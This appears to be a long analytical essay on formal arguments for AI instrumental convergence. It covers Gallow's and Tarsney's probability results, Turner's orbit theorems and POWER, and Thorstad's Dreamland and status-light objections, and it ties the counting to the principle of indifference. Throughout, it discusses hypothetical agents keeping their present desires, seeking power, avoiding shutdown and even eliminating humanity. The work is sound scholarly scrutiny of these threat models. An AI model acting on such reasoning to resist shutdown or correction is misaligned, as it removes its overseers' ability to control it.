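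Gallow proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But when there are three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the one Sia most prefers, and Gallow finds three such biases.

The first is towards leaving less to chance. To derive it, Gallow adds the assumption that the value of every world follows the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This makes the values independent and identically distributed, and therefore exchangeable. An option that leads to worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on then has an expected utility whose standard deviation is

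σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where σ is the standard deviation for a single world. Averaging over several worlds narrows the spread, and an option with a narrow spread is less often the best (or the worst). If one option leads to a single world for certain and two others each lead to four worlds with equal probability, the certain option is best about 40% of the time and the others about 30% each. An illustration in the paper has a similar split of 38%, 33% and 29%.

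Sia's second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that Sia will choose between a and b, and can first switch to new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of a and b it now prefers. If it switches, it gets a with changed desires, which it may value differently from a with its present desires. Gallow shows that keeping them is more than 50% likely. If the three values are independent and identically distributed, the probability is 2/3, just as for waiting and candy, because switching is best only if a with changed desires has the highest value of the three.

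The third bias is towards having more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With 100 equally uncertain prizes, today's prize is the best 1% of the time, so Sia waits with probability 99%.

This effect is strong, but it can favour risking death over staying safe. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which brings another choice if it survives. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so a Sia that picks a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, all else being equal. Gallow also argues that eliminating humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on it, and that the human response could make such a plan unpredictable. Thorstad uses the point about fewer choices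 against the step from keeping options open to disempowering people. Gallow warns that an option can be more likely than some alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they still rarely pick it.

Gallow and Tarsney also describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets a world include the choice that led to it, so being alive and idle is a different world from being dead, and Sia may care about the difference. A surviving Sia therefore can't reproduce the results of its own destruction, and the argument from inclusion no longer shows that survival is the better choice. Part of their disagreement about survival is about how to describe outcomes rather than how likely the goals are.

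### The challenge to name a better distribution

Gallow posted an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a forum. When a reader doubted that its models matched reality, Gallow replied that the decision theory was standard and that anyone who objected to the distribution over desires should say which one to use instead. This is a fair request of anyone who says that an agent will "likely" seek power, since "likely" has no clear meaning without a distribution.

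One other commenter thought we should expect similar worlds to have similar values, which violates the independence condition, and another suggested a distribution with correlations between worlds. These criticisms are also a problem for Tarsney's symmetry condition, which allows correlations but requires them to be the same for every pair of outcomes. The value of candy, for example, can't be more closely correlated with the value of chocolate than with the value of a hug.

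The commenter who raised similarity also argued that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one that the training procedure produces. This answers Gallow's challenge, but nobody can derive that distribution from first principles. Gallow reaches a similar view in the published paper and ends it by calling for empirical work on what future systems will want.

Another commenter accepted a similar distribution but expected most agents drawn from it to begin by gaining technology and resources. Gallow replied that more plans begin this way, which favours such steps, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which effect was stronger. The commenter then pointed out that two complete plans can be equally likely to be preferred even when nearly all the best plans begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology. The result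 about pairs of plans is therefore poor evidence against instrumental convergence in first steps.

### Does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

The best argument that it does rests on the principle of indifference, which follows from the idea that beliefs need reasons. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, calls this close to a platitude and describes a derivation by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose we know so little about some outcomes that swapping the labels of any two doesn't change our state of knowledge. Our probabilities must then also stay the same under every such swap, so they must be equal, as they were for the members of an orbit. The same reasoning, applied to the labels in a utility function, gives Tarsney's symmetry condition.

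Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, appeals to the intuition that our confidence in any one outcome should fall as we add others. For example, we should be more confident that an agent wants candy if we know only that it wants one of three things than if we know only that it wants one of a thousand. Assigning equal probabilities explains this. If ignorance instead means that the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, it is hard to see why adding possibilities should matter.

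The best argument on the other side is that ignorance is symmetric but doesn't have to be represented by a probability. In *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, de Cooman and Miranda (2008) compare two people about to see a coin toss. One knows that the coin is fair. The other knows nothing about the coin, which could even have two heads or two tails. If each must assign a single probability to heads and treat heads and tails alike, both must assign 1/2. But the first person is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, while the second has no basis for choosing. An extra cent for betting on heads should sway the first person but needn't sway the second.

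De Cooman and Miranda represent the second person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The set can be symmetric even if its members are not, a property they call weak invariance. Strong invariance requires every member to be symmetric. For example, the earlier analyst's prior that leans towards candy forms a weakly invariant set together with its two permutations. The probability that waiting is better is then 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the member. If the set contains every possible prior over the candy, chocolate and hug goals, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Strong invariance allows only the equal split, which gives 2/3.

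Norton goes further and argues that complete ignorance is a state in which every proposition that could be true or false gets the same degree of belief, even when one proposition is part of another. On this view, complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. "The agent wants chocolate" and "the agent wants chocolate or a hug" get the same degree of belief, so the larger number of goals that favour waiting gives us no more reason to expect it. To assign equal probabilities, we have to know enough to choose one way of dividing up the possibilities, and Norton argues that different divisions lead to contradictory answers.

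Filomeno defends an intermediate position in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*. In the paper's example, an explorer is looking for treasure hidden in one of ten chests. One path leads to two of the chests and another leads to the other eight, and the explorer knows nothing else. Filomeno argues that the explorer should be more confident in the path with eight chests, without giving each chest a probability of 1/10. The same rule would make us more confident in waiting, since it is better under four of the six orders, without committing us to a probability of 2/3 that it is better.

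This comes close to reading "most" as a bare comparison, and it may be what some readers of the orbit theorems have in mind. But it still gives a larger group of possibilities more weight than a smaller one, and Filomeno limits it to cases where we know exactly what the possibilities are. We also can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing an agent from resisting shutdown, because that depends on how likely resistance is, not only on which choice is more likely.

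De Cooman and Miranda's coin is, to my mind, a convincing case against the step from ignorance alone to equal probabilities.

 

A single probability of 1/2 describes both people, even though they have different evidence and should respond differently to small changes in a bet. Someone who knows that a process is unbiased between outcomes is like the person with the fair coin, and can use the figure of 2/3. Someone who knows nothing about the process is like the other person, and if they have to act on a single number, 2/3 is the least arbitrary choice. But choosing it is a decision about how to act under ignorance and doesn't reveal anything about the agent.

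Tarsney's definition combines the two treatments of ignorance. It represents ignorance about the list of utilities with a set of priors, because convergence has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. It represents ignorance about which outcome gets which utility by requiring every prior in the set to be symmetric. Leaving the list open prevents a complete ranking. If we also left the assignment open, the results for the two relabelled relations would no longer follow.

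### What an explicit premise makes possible

Stating symmetry as a premise lets us check which results depend on it. Someone who rejects symmetry altogether can still accept Tarsney's results for inclusion and interiority, and with them the attraction of absolute power. The word "most" doesn't distinguish these cases from the waiting and candy cases, where the forecast does depend on symmetry.

Critics can also object to one condition at a time, as the commenters did with independence, and work out how the forecast changes. For example, suppose chocolate and a hug are so similar that an agent always values them equally, and that this shared value and the value of candy are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Waiting is then better with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3.

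Stating the premise explicitly also makes clear what remains to be shown. Tarsney states that the paper gives no argument for regarding the goals of real AI agents as randomly generated, or anything close to it. Gallow grants random sampling for the sake of argument, but says it is reasonable to think that training an agent for a task makes a desire to perform that task more likely than other desires.

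## A shutdown state split into many states: how the count depends on description

Gallow and Tarsney both take a list of possible outcomes as given, just as the orbit theorems take a list of states. But we can often list the same situation in more than one way, and splitting one item into several changes how often a permutation puts the highest reward on that item or one of its parts.

### Dreamland

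Thorstad bases an objection on this, using an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper. An agent starts between two rooms and can enter either one, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room contains a few states to move between, and the right-hand room offers slightly more options than the left. By the orbit theorems, going right beats going left for most permutations, and going left beats shutting down for most permutations.

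Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave but can move between freely, reaching any state from any other in one step. A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem used to argue that most agents avoid shutdown then supports the conclusion that most agents enter Dreamland, at every discount rate. If the states in Dreamland stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, then it seems that designers who can't get most agents to shut down can still get them to carry out these processes.

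Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the style of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. If an agent treats a huge network much as it would treat a single state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

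### The robot with a status light

We can calculate the effect for the robot that goes left to Off or right to Workshop or Garden. Suppose it has a status light that works only while the robot is off. The robot can set the light to any of m colours, and the colour is part of the state. This splits Off into m states. The robot can stay in any of them or switch to another, but it can't turn itself back on.

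Under average reward, the robot does best by ending up in whichever of the m + 2 final states has the highest reward. If all the rewards are different, each final state has the highest reward in an equal share of the orbit, so shutdown is strictly better in m/(m + 2) of the orbit. The POWER ranking changes too. With uniform IID rewards, an Off state has POWER m/(m + 1), the mean of the largest of m draws, while Hall's POWER stays at 2/3.

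| Colours (m) | Share of the orbit that favours shutdown | POWER of an Off state | Share that favours shutdown if all colours must have the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 4/5 | 8/9 | 1/3 |

In the last column, the robot's reward doesn't depend on the colour of its light, so there are only three rewards to assign, one each for shutdown, Workshop and Garden. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six arrangements, however many colours there are.

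This last column combines counts from three orbits of the enlarged environment. With two colours, giving shutdown a reward of 3 produces the list 3, 3, 2, 1. Giving it 2 produces 3, 2, 2, 1, and giving it 1 produces 3, 2, 1, 1. Each list belongs to a different orbit. In the orbit of 3, 3, 2, 1, the two reward functions that value the colours equally both favour shutdown. In the other two orbits, all four such functions favour survival. Getting 1/3 means giving the three orbits equal weight, which an exchangeable prior over the four final states doesn't require. Someone who says that the robot would value the colours equally therefore needs a prior that is symmetric between the three endings instead of between the four states.

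Splitting helps shutdown only if the robot can choose among the copies. Suppose a two-colour light comes on in a random colour at shutdown and stays that colour, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown is then a gamble between two rewards, and is strictly better in only 1/6 of the orbit, with ties in another 1/6. The count also depends on what else we split. If the light works everywhere, Workshop and Garden have m versions each, and shutdown's share returns to 1/3. In general, shutdown's share is m/(m + n), where n is the number of final states the robot could reach by surviving. More detailed descriptions will usually add more to n than to m, because a working robot can affect more of its surroundings than one that is off. To reverse the count, someone has to build a shutdown region with more final states than the rest of the environment.

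### Does the environment supply the list?

Turner had already answered a related objection in the post *MDPs are not subjective*. The objection is that a dead end in an MDP might really be a million states that look alike to us, so the theorems depend on how a modeller chooses to describe the world. Turner once agreed with this but later rejected it. An agent that learns to play Pac-Man receives observations in one format, such as game screens, and sends out actions in another. If what the agent sees next depends only on the current screen and its latest action, these two encodings and the rules of the game determine the states. The claim that the game-over screen is really "5 googolplex" different states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and we can check that it is false.

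This answer works against imaginary copies but not against Dreamland or the status light, where the extra states are real and the agent can tell them apart. For such cases Turner accepts what the count implies, writing that if designers could specify reward functions that distinguished all those game-over states, optimal policies would tend to "die" immediately.

That is consistent, but hard to accept as a forecast. If a safety team installed the eight-colour light, the count would imply that the chance of the robot accepting shutdown had risen from 1/3 to 4/5. Few people would believe this, because being able to write a reward function that distinguishes eight colours doesn't make anyone likely to write one. The same doubt applies to the original 1/3, which also came from counting the reward functions that someone could write.

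The post also appeared on a forum as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where a commenter replied that the subjective choice had only moved to the interface. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Staying alive would then offer no more options than dying. The commenter thought reasonable encodings, which balance simplicity against performance, would mostly agree about power-seeking. Turner said the encoding need not be unique, and that one can predict what will happen by considering the environment and the encodings designers might use, fixing a distribution over reward functions for each encoding, and then applying the theory. Each of these distributions is a prior over goals, so the list of states alone is not enough to make the forecast.

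Another commenter, ofer, proposed adding a log of all the agent's past actions to the state. The log affects nothing else, but it makes every sequence of actions lead to a different state. Suppose the robot presses one of two buttons at each step, wherever it is, and the log records its first ten presses. There are then 1,024 final states. The half whose logs begin with going left are shutdown states, and the other half are divided between Workshop and Garden. Shutdown's share of the orbit therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and survival loses its majority.

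Turner agreed that the majority disappears if we count all the logged states equally. But a uniform prior over the original states becomes, in the logged environment, a prior over reward functions that ignore the log, and it still favours avoiding shutdown. Turner expected real goals to be structured in some such way. He also objected that the log is an odd device because, unlike an ordinary security camera, it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. Thorstad has sympathy for the main part of this answer, that agents won't care about the difference between the copies. That may well be true, but it is a belief about which goals are likely.

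### The older paradoxes

The principle of indifference gives different answers under different descriptions of the same problem. Joseph Bertrand gave a famous example in the late 1880s. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, 1/3 if its endpoints are uniform around the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, quotes Bertrand's verdict that none of the three answers is false, none is correct, and the question is badly posed.

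Bas van Fraassen gives a simpler case in *Indifference*, a chapter published in 1989. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. If we treat edge length as uniform, the answer is 1/2. We could also ask whether a side's area is below 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, or whether the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8. Treating area as uniform gives 1/4, and treating volume as uniform gives 1/8. The three questions are logically equivalent, so they should have the same answer.

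The orbit theorems avoid part of this problem. If we square every reward, or apply any other increasing function to them all, an exchangeable prior stays exchangeable and the same final state still has the highest reward. The choice of reward scale therefore doesn't matter in the robot's case, unlike the choice between length and volume.

The problem returns when we choose how to list the states. Suppose the robot has ten final states, eight of them shutdown states that differ only in colour, with an exchangeable prior over their rewards and no ties. If we instead describe the robot as having three endings and score shutdown by its best colour, the prior over the three scores is not exchangeable, because shutdown has the highest score with probability 4/5. Similarly, a uniform distribution over a cube's edge length is not uniform over its volume.

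Some alternative descriptions are more plausible than others. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, considers an unknown playing card. Counting cards gives the four of clubs a probability of 1/52. Dividing the possibilities into "three", "four" and "something else", and then dividing the fours into clubs and others, gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Huemer finds the first division clearly more natural. Turner could likewise say that counting Pac-Man's game screens is more natural than counting 5 googolplex invisible variants. With the status light, though, counting states and counting endings both seem natural, and they give different results.

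### Which permutations to allow

The count also depends on which permutations define an orbit. Turner and colleagues need only one suitable permutation to prove a majority, but they define orbits using every permutation of the states, including many that don't preserve the environment's dynamics. For example, some move Off's reward to Start, which the robot leaves after a single step.

In the original environment with one Off state, swapping Workshop and Garden is the only relabelling, apart from doing nothing, that leaves the dynamics unchanged. The swap between Off and Workshop, which is used to prove the theorem, changes the dynamics because Off is one step from Start and Workshop is two. The theorem only requires that swap to match up the places where the robot can end up.

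We could allow a different collection of permutations, but it must be a group to produce well-defined orbits. A group includes the reverse of each of its permutations and the result of doing any two in succession. The orbits depend on which group we choose. The table shows what four groups imply for the robot when its three final rewards are all different.

| Permutations allowed | What holds in every orbit |
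|---|---|
| Workshop ↔ Garden | Nothing: an orbit can favour left entirely or right entirely |
| Off ↔ Workshop | At least as many members favour right as left |
| Rotations, Off → Workshop → Garden → Off | Exactly 2/3 favour right |
| All permutations of the five states | Exactly 2/3 favour right |

The pairing proof works for any group that contains the swap between Off and Workshop. The exact figure of 2/3 requires only that the group can move Off's reward to each of the other endings. Rotations do this, so the full group is unnecessary for that figure.

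But if the only permutation allowed is the swap between Workshop and Garden, the reward function that gives 1 to Off and 0 elsewhere is the only member of its orbit, and it favours left. So someone who allows only relabellings that preserve the dynamics gets no majority. Allowing a larger group of permutations means assuming more about the goals, because more relabellings have to leave the prior unchanged. By allowing all permutations, Turner and colleagues treat the assignment of rewards as unrelated to how the environment works. That would be reasonable if goals arose independently of the dynamics.

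### Jaynes: symmetries of the problem

Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it to problems instead of events. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the size or the position of the circle, so if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on either.

Jaynes finds that if a change in the circle's size is to make no difference, the density of the chord's midpoint at distance r from the centre must be proportional to r^(q − 2) for some positive q. The chord is then longer than the triangle's side with probability (1/2)^q. The size requirement excludes the answer 1/3, because endpoints that are uniform on one circle are not uniform on a smaller circle inside it. Requiring that a small shift of the circle also make no difference forces q = 1, which gives a probability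 of 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predictions.

Papers disagree about whether this answer is unique. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that all three classical answers can follow from the same symmetries of rotation, scale and position. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) holds that indifference requires only rotational symmetry, which is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. The orbit case is simpler because, once we choose a group of permutations, each finite orbit has exactly one symmetric distribution.

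Jaynes's example of a shuffled deck is a closer parallel. A poker problem doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the answer must stay the same under all 52! reorderings. If the hands that players actually get depend on the initial order, we conclude that someone isn't shuffling properly. An exchangeable prior over goals likewise amounts to shuffling a list of rewards and dealing them out to the states.

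But this supports the count only if swapping two rewards leaves an equivalent problem. We know that Off is one step away and that entering it ends the robot's activity. If that knowledge is part of the problem, the only symmetry left is the swap between Workshop and Garden, and the chance that Off has the highest reward could be anything. Jaynes also warns that having no reason to prefer one event to another doesn't make them occur equally often. The straws matched the prediction because the person tossing them lacked the skill to control where they landed. A similar argument for goals would have to show that whatever produces the agent's reward function has equally little control over which state gets which reward.

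Jaynes's method also doesn't determine how finely to describe shutdown. If the problem leaves this open, the answer should be the same for one colour as for eight, but we get 1/3 and 4/5. Jaynes recognised a similar difficulty in a puzzle about mixing wine and water, where so much is unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every symmetry. Van Fraassen illustrates the puzzle with a glass holding 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc each of wine and water. Treating the unit of measurement as irrelevant resolves the cube factory problem for ranges that exclude zero. Here, the same method gives two probabilities that at least half the liquid is water: 0.267 using water's share of the total, and 0.5 using the ratio of wine to water. Van Fraassen concludes that symmetry can settle a problem only after we have modelled it, and that modelling it involves substantive assumptions.

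### Huemer: start from what explains the rest

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel distinguishes two ways out of the paradox. One separates the question into several questions, and the other shows that it was well posed. Huemer proposes a partial version of the second, in which, when two ways of dividing up the possibilities conflict, we should assign equal probabilities under the one that explains the other.

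For example, suppose someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then sets a lamp to on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if "on" and "off" are treated as equally likely, but 1/3 if the three colours are. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble's colour explains the lamp's state. In a second example, an artificial brain is in one of 4 million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Huemer puts the probability of pain at 0.025, rather than treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely, because the physical state explains the feeling.

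*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) likewise says to apply indifference at the level where the randomization happens. Huemer admits that the rule doesn't resolve every case. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson doubts that it settles the cube factory problem, and argues that even at the most basic level there can be several ways to divide the possibilities.

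The forecast is about which reward function the robot has. Whatever produced that function, such as a designer's decision or a training process, explains this, but the states the robot might visit later don't. So the brain example doesn't support counting each colour of the robot's light separately, even though the detailed states are more basic than the general fact of being off. Huemer's rule does apply to the orbit case, but it calls for indifference over the possible causes of a goal, not over the goal's permutations.

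These can give very different results. Suppose we know that the robot's reward depends only on its location, because the program that computes the reward never reads the light. The light's colour then doesn't affect the reward, so adding more colours can't make shutdown more attractive. If we also have no reason to expect the program to give one place a higher reward than another, the probability that shutdown is best is 1/3, whether the light has one colour or eight.

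## Rewards built from features: when the permuted goal cannot be specified

A program that never reads the robot's status light has to give every colour the same reward. It could never produce most permutations of that reward, because they would give the colours different values. The orbit argument assumes that the set of goals we might specify is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every permutation of each of its members. Turner has conceded that this assumption is unrealistic and that cases like the status light are the usual ones. Designers reward things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or a solved Rubik's cube in a robot's hand. A typical permutation of such a reward gives one state a high value and a similar state a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference. Nobody could choose each state's reward independently in an environment with a trillion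 states.

Turner therefore asked which permutations are still available when rewards depend on a few features of each state, and whether they are enough to prove a majority.

### A grid with three shapes

Turner's example is a grid of six squares. The agent starts on a blank square between two sides. The left side has a blank square and a triangle, and the right side has a blank square, a circle and a star. The agent can stop on any square it reaches, and it maximizes average reward, so only the square where it stops matters.

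If every square can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees that going right is at least as good as going left in at least half of every orbit, because the two squares on the left fit into the three on the right only once. Turner conjectured a share of 3/5, which is the exact share when all the rewards are different.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The designer chooses three weights, one for each shape, and blank squares get 0. Swapping the triangle's weight with either the circle's or the star's turns any choice of weights that favours left into one that favours right. Because there are two such swaps, the guarantee rises to 2/3.

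Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The six squares then have the rewards 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which can be arranged in 120 ways. Right is better in 72 of these and left in 48. The designer can specify only the 6 arrangements that leave all three blank squares at 0, which make up 5% of the orbit. Right is better in 4 of those 6, a larger share than in the full orbit.

Other features weaken the result. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are two weights to permute, and swapping them reverses the agent's preference. The agent then prefers survival under only half of the permutations, even in an environment where permuting the rewards of individual states would favour survival by 1,000 to 1.

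Some features remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose the reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's coordinates and the designer chooses a and b. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Exchanging the two coordinates turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which the agent can't reach by going right, even though the layout looks symmetrical.

Right is strictly better exactly when 2a + b is positive. If a and b are both negative, 2a + b is negative even after we swap them, so the whole orbit favours left. If both are positive, the whole orbit favours right. The forecast depends on whether designers tend to reward high coordinates or low ones, and we can't learn that by permuting the weights. A prior that makes each pair of weights as likely as its negative would give the two sides equal chances, by the same reflection that Gallow's second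 condition allows.

### When permuting features matches permuting states

Turner gives a condition under which the original argument carries over to features. Let φ be the permutation of states that the argument uses, and let feat(s) be the list of features of state s. The condition is that some permutation π of the features satisfies

feat(φ(s)) = π(feat(s)) for every state s.

In words, permuting a state and then reading its features gives the same list as reading the original state's features and then permuting them. This means that the two operations commute.

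To see why this helps, write α for the designer's weights. The reward of s is feat(s) · α, the sum of each feature times its weight. Permuting the features and the weights together leaves this sum unchanged, so

feat(φ(s)) · π(α) = π(feat(s)) · π(α) = feat(s) · α.

Under the permuted weights, φ(s) therefore gets the reward that s had under the original weights. The designer can still write the permuted reward function by using the same features with different weights.

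In the grid of shapes, let φ swap the triangle with the circle and the left blank square with the right one. The triangle's features are (1, 0, 0) and the circle's are (0, 1, 0), so exchanging the first two features turns one into the other. The blank squares' features are all zeros, which no exchange changes. In the coordinate example, φ would have to send (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but reordering coordinates can't change a sign.

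The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With one dead state and two live ones, no permutation of the three states can exchange the features "dead" and "alive", because two states would have to become dead and only one is. Exchanging the weights on the two features still reverses every preference, which is enough for an even split.

### Plausible goals and their partners

Features are only one way to limit which goals a designer might specify. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a condition that covers any set of plausible goals, which they call Θ. They count only the part of each orbit that lies inside Θ. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. At least n times as many plausible goals favour B as favour A if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations that do the following to every plausible goal favouring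 A:

1. They produce goals that favour B.
2. They produce goals that are also in Θ.
3. They never produce the same goal twice, whether from one starting goal or from two.

So only the goals that favour A need plausible partners, and only under the permutations used in the argument. Θ doesn't need to be closed under every permutation.

In the choice between candy and waiting, the full orbit of the rewards 3, 2 and 1 contains four goals that favour waiting and two that favour candy. Suppose, as an invented restriction, that nobody would specify a goal that ranks the hug highest. This removes two of the waiting goals and leaves two on each side. Each candy goal loses the partner made by swapping candy and the hug, but it still has a plausible partner made by swapping candy and chocolate, so candy can't take the lead.

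Suppose also that nobody would rank candy last. Three goals remain:

| Plausible goal (candy, chocolate, hug) | Better choice | After swapping candy and chocolate | After swapping candy and hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | candy | 2, 3, 1: plausible | 1, 2, 3: not plausible |
| 3, 1, 2 | candy | 1, 3, 2: not plausible | 2, 1, 3: not plausible |
| 2, 3, 1 | waiting | – | – |

Of the three orders that are still plausible goals, two favour candy and one favours waiting. The one that favours waiting is already paired with the first candy goal, so the second has no plausible partner. The orbit theorem still holds for all six orders, but no one would now specify the other three as goals.

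Again, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we rule out ranking candy last but allow the hug to come first, two plausible goals favour waiting and two favour not waiting. The counts are equal even though no single permutation pairs the goals on one side with those on the other.

Calling a goal implausible in this sense means giving it zero probability. If a candy goal has positive probability and one of its partners has none, the earlier bound of k/(k + ρ) guarantees nothing, because no finite ρ can express how much more likely the candy goal is. Closure is therefore a claim about which goals have nonzero probability. Counting the remaining goals equally also assumes that goals in the same orbit are equally likely.

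### When the whole orbit agrees

Turner also applied this reasoning to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Suppose that designers train a network by rewarding it at the end of each game with a weighted sum of the resources it holds, while the opponent's strategy and the training method stay fixed. Turner distinguishes three cases:

- If all the weights are zero, every game earns the same reward. Training changes nothing, and the untrained network soon loses.
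- If all the weights are negative, the network learns to get rid of its resources and then has no reason to care whether it loses.
- If any weight is positive, the network learns to gather as much of that resource as possible, which requires staying in the game.

Permuting the weights doesn't change how many are positive, so every member of an orbit falls into the same case. If a designer's list of weights includes a positive one, so do all its permutations, and we needn't ask which permutations are plausible. As with Tarsney's choice between removing and boosting an outcome, the forecast depends on the list of values, not on how we assign them. The forecast's main premise is that designers will usually want the agent to have more of something. Turner acknowledged that one could have reached these conclusions without the theorems.

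A reader questioned the second case, suggesting that an agent that wants few resources in a competitive game might first cripple its opponent so that nobody could interfere while it spent what it had. Turner replied that the example assumes a fixed opponent and small starting resources, which the agent can use up by building a unit or two. In other games, negative weights could well reward power-seeking, so we can't tell from the sign of the weights whether they reward power-seeking unless we also know the rules of the game.

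Turner and Tadepalli discuss a similar reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure in a series of rooms. Each item has its own positive weight. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key, while one that explores three more rooms can finish with a sword, or with both. They argue that an agent trained to stay must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. But an agent that can finish with both items earns more by leaving the room, whichever item is worth more. If training finds the best policy, this is another case in which every reward in the orbit makes the agent leave.

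### Actions, observations and states

So far, restricting the goals has removed members from an orbit that already had a majority. Restrictions can also create a majority. Turner found this by returning to the agent that flips one pixel of its webcam image at each step. With a four-pixel image and a 50-step episode, we can compare flipping the fatal pixel first with flipping a harmless one.

| What utility can depend on | Possibilities after the fatal pixel | Possibilities after a harmless pixel | Guaranteed share for which surviving is at least as good |
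|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
| The final state only | 1 | 16, by Turner's count | 16/17 |

The number 4⁴⁹ is about 3 × 10²⁹. The 16 in the last row should be 8. The agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 steps it has made an even number of flips and can reach only 8 of the 16 images. The guaranteed share is therefore 8/9, which doesn't affect Turner's comparison.

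In the first row, the agent's reward can depend on which buttons it presses, even when pressing them has no effect. The agent has as many possible sequences of presses after dying as after surviving. A permutation can therefore swap all the histories that begin with death with all those that begin with survival, so every orbit splits evenly. The log of past actions in the previous section had the same effect.

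The second row restricts the plausible goals to those that ignore actions. Such a goal gives all 4⁴⁹ histories that begin with death the same utility, because the agent observes the same thing in each. The exchange from the first row gives those histories the various utilities that belonged to survival. Utility then depends on what the agent presses after death, so the result is not a plausible goal. The set of plausible goals is therefore not closed under the permutation that kept the two sides even. A smaller exchange, between the single observation history after death and any one of those after survival, does produce another goal that ignores actions. There are 4⁴⁹ such exchanges.

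The goals in the third row are restricted further, to those that depend only on the final state, and the guarantee becomes weaker. So we can't tell from how severe a restriction is whether it will strengthen the case for instrumental convergence. We have to check which exchanges are still possible under it.

Many utility functions over actions and observations ignore the actions, so they belong in the second row as well as the first, which puzzled one reader. These functions are a tiny part of the larger set, so counting every function equally gives them little weight. Someone who expects real goals to ignore the buttons, as Turner did in the case of the log, will start from the second row.

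### The same condition in optimization

Researchers had studied closure under permutation two decades earlier in work on the no-free-lunch theorems. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the search methods those theorems cover perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint (2003) restate this theorem in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* and calculate how rare such sets are.

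*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows why a missing permutation matters. Suppose g is a permutation of f, one algorithm evaluates the points in a fixed order, and a second evaluates them in the order that undoes the permutation. The second algorithm then gets the same sequence of values on g as the first gets on f. If an algorithm scores 1 for getting exactly that sequence and 0 otherwise, the first algorithm's average score is the probability of f, and the second's is the probability of g. These averages are equal only if f and g are equally likely, and if g is missing from the set, its probability is zero.

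On three points there are 8 functions that take only the values 0 and 1, and permuting the points can turn one into another exactly when both have the same number of 1s. The orbits therefore have 1, 3, 3 and 1 members. A closed set contains either all of an orbit or none of it, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. On four points there are 16 functions in five orbits, which gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535. On eight points, the proportion of closed sets is about 10⁻⁷⁴.

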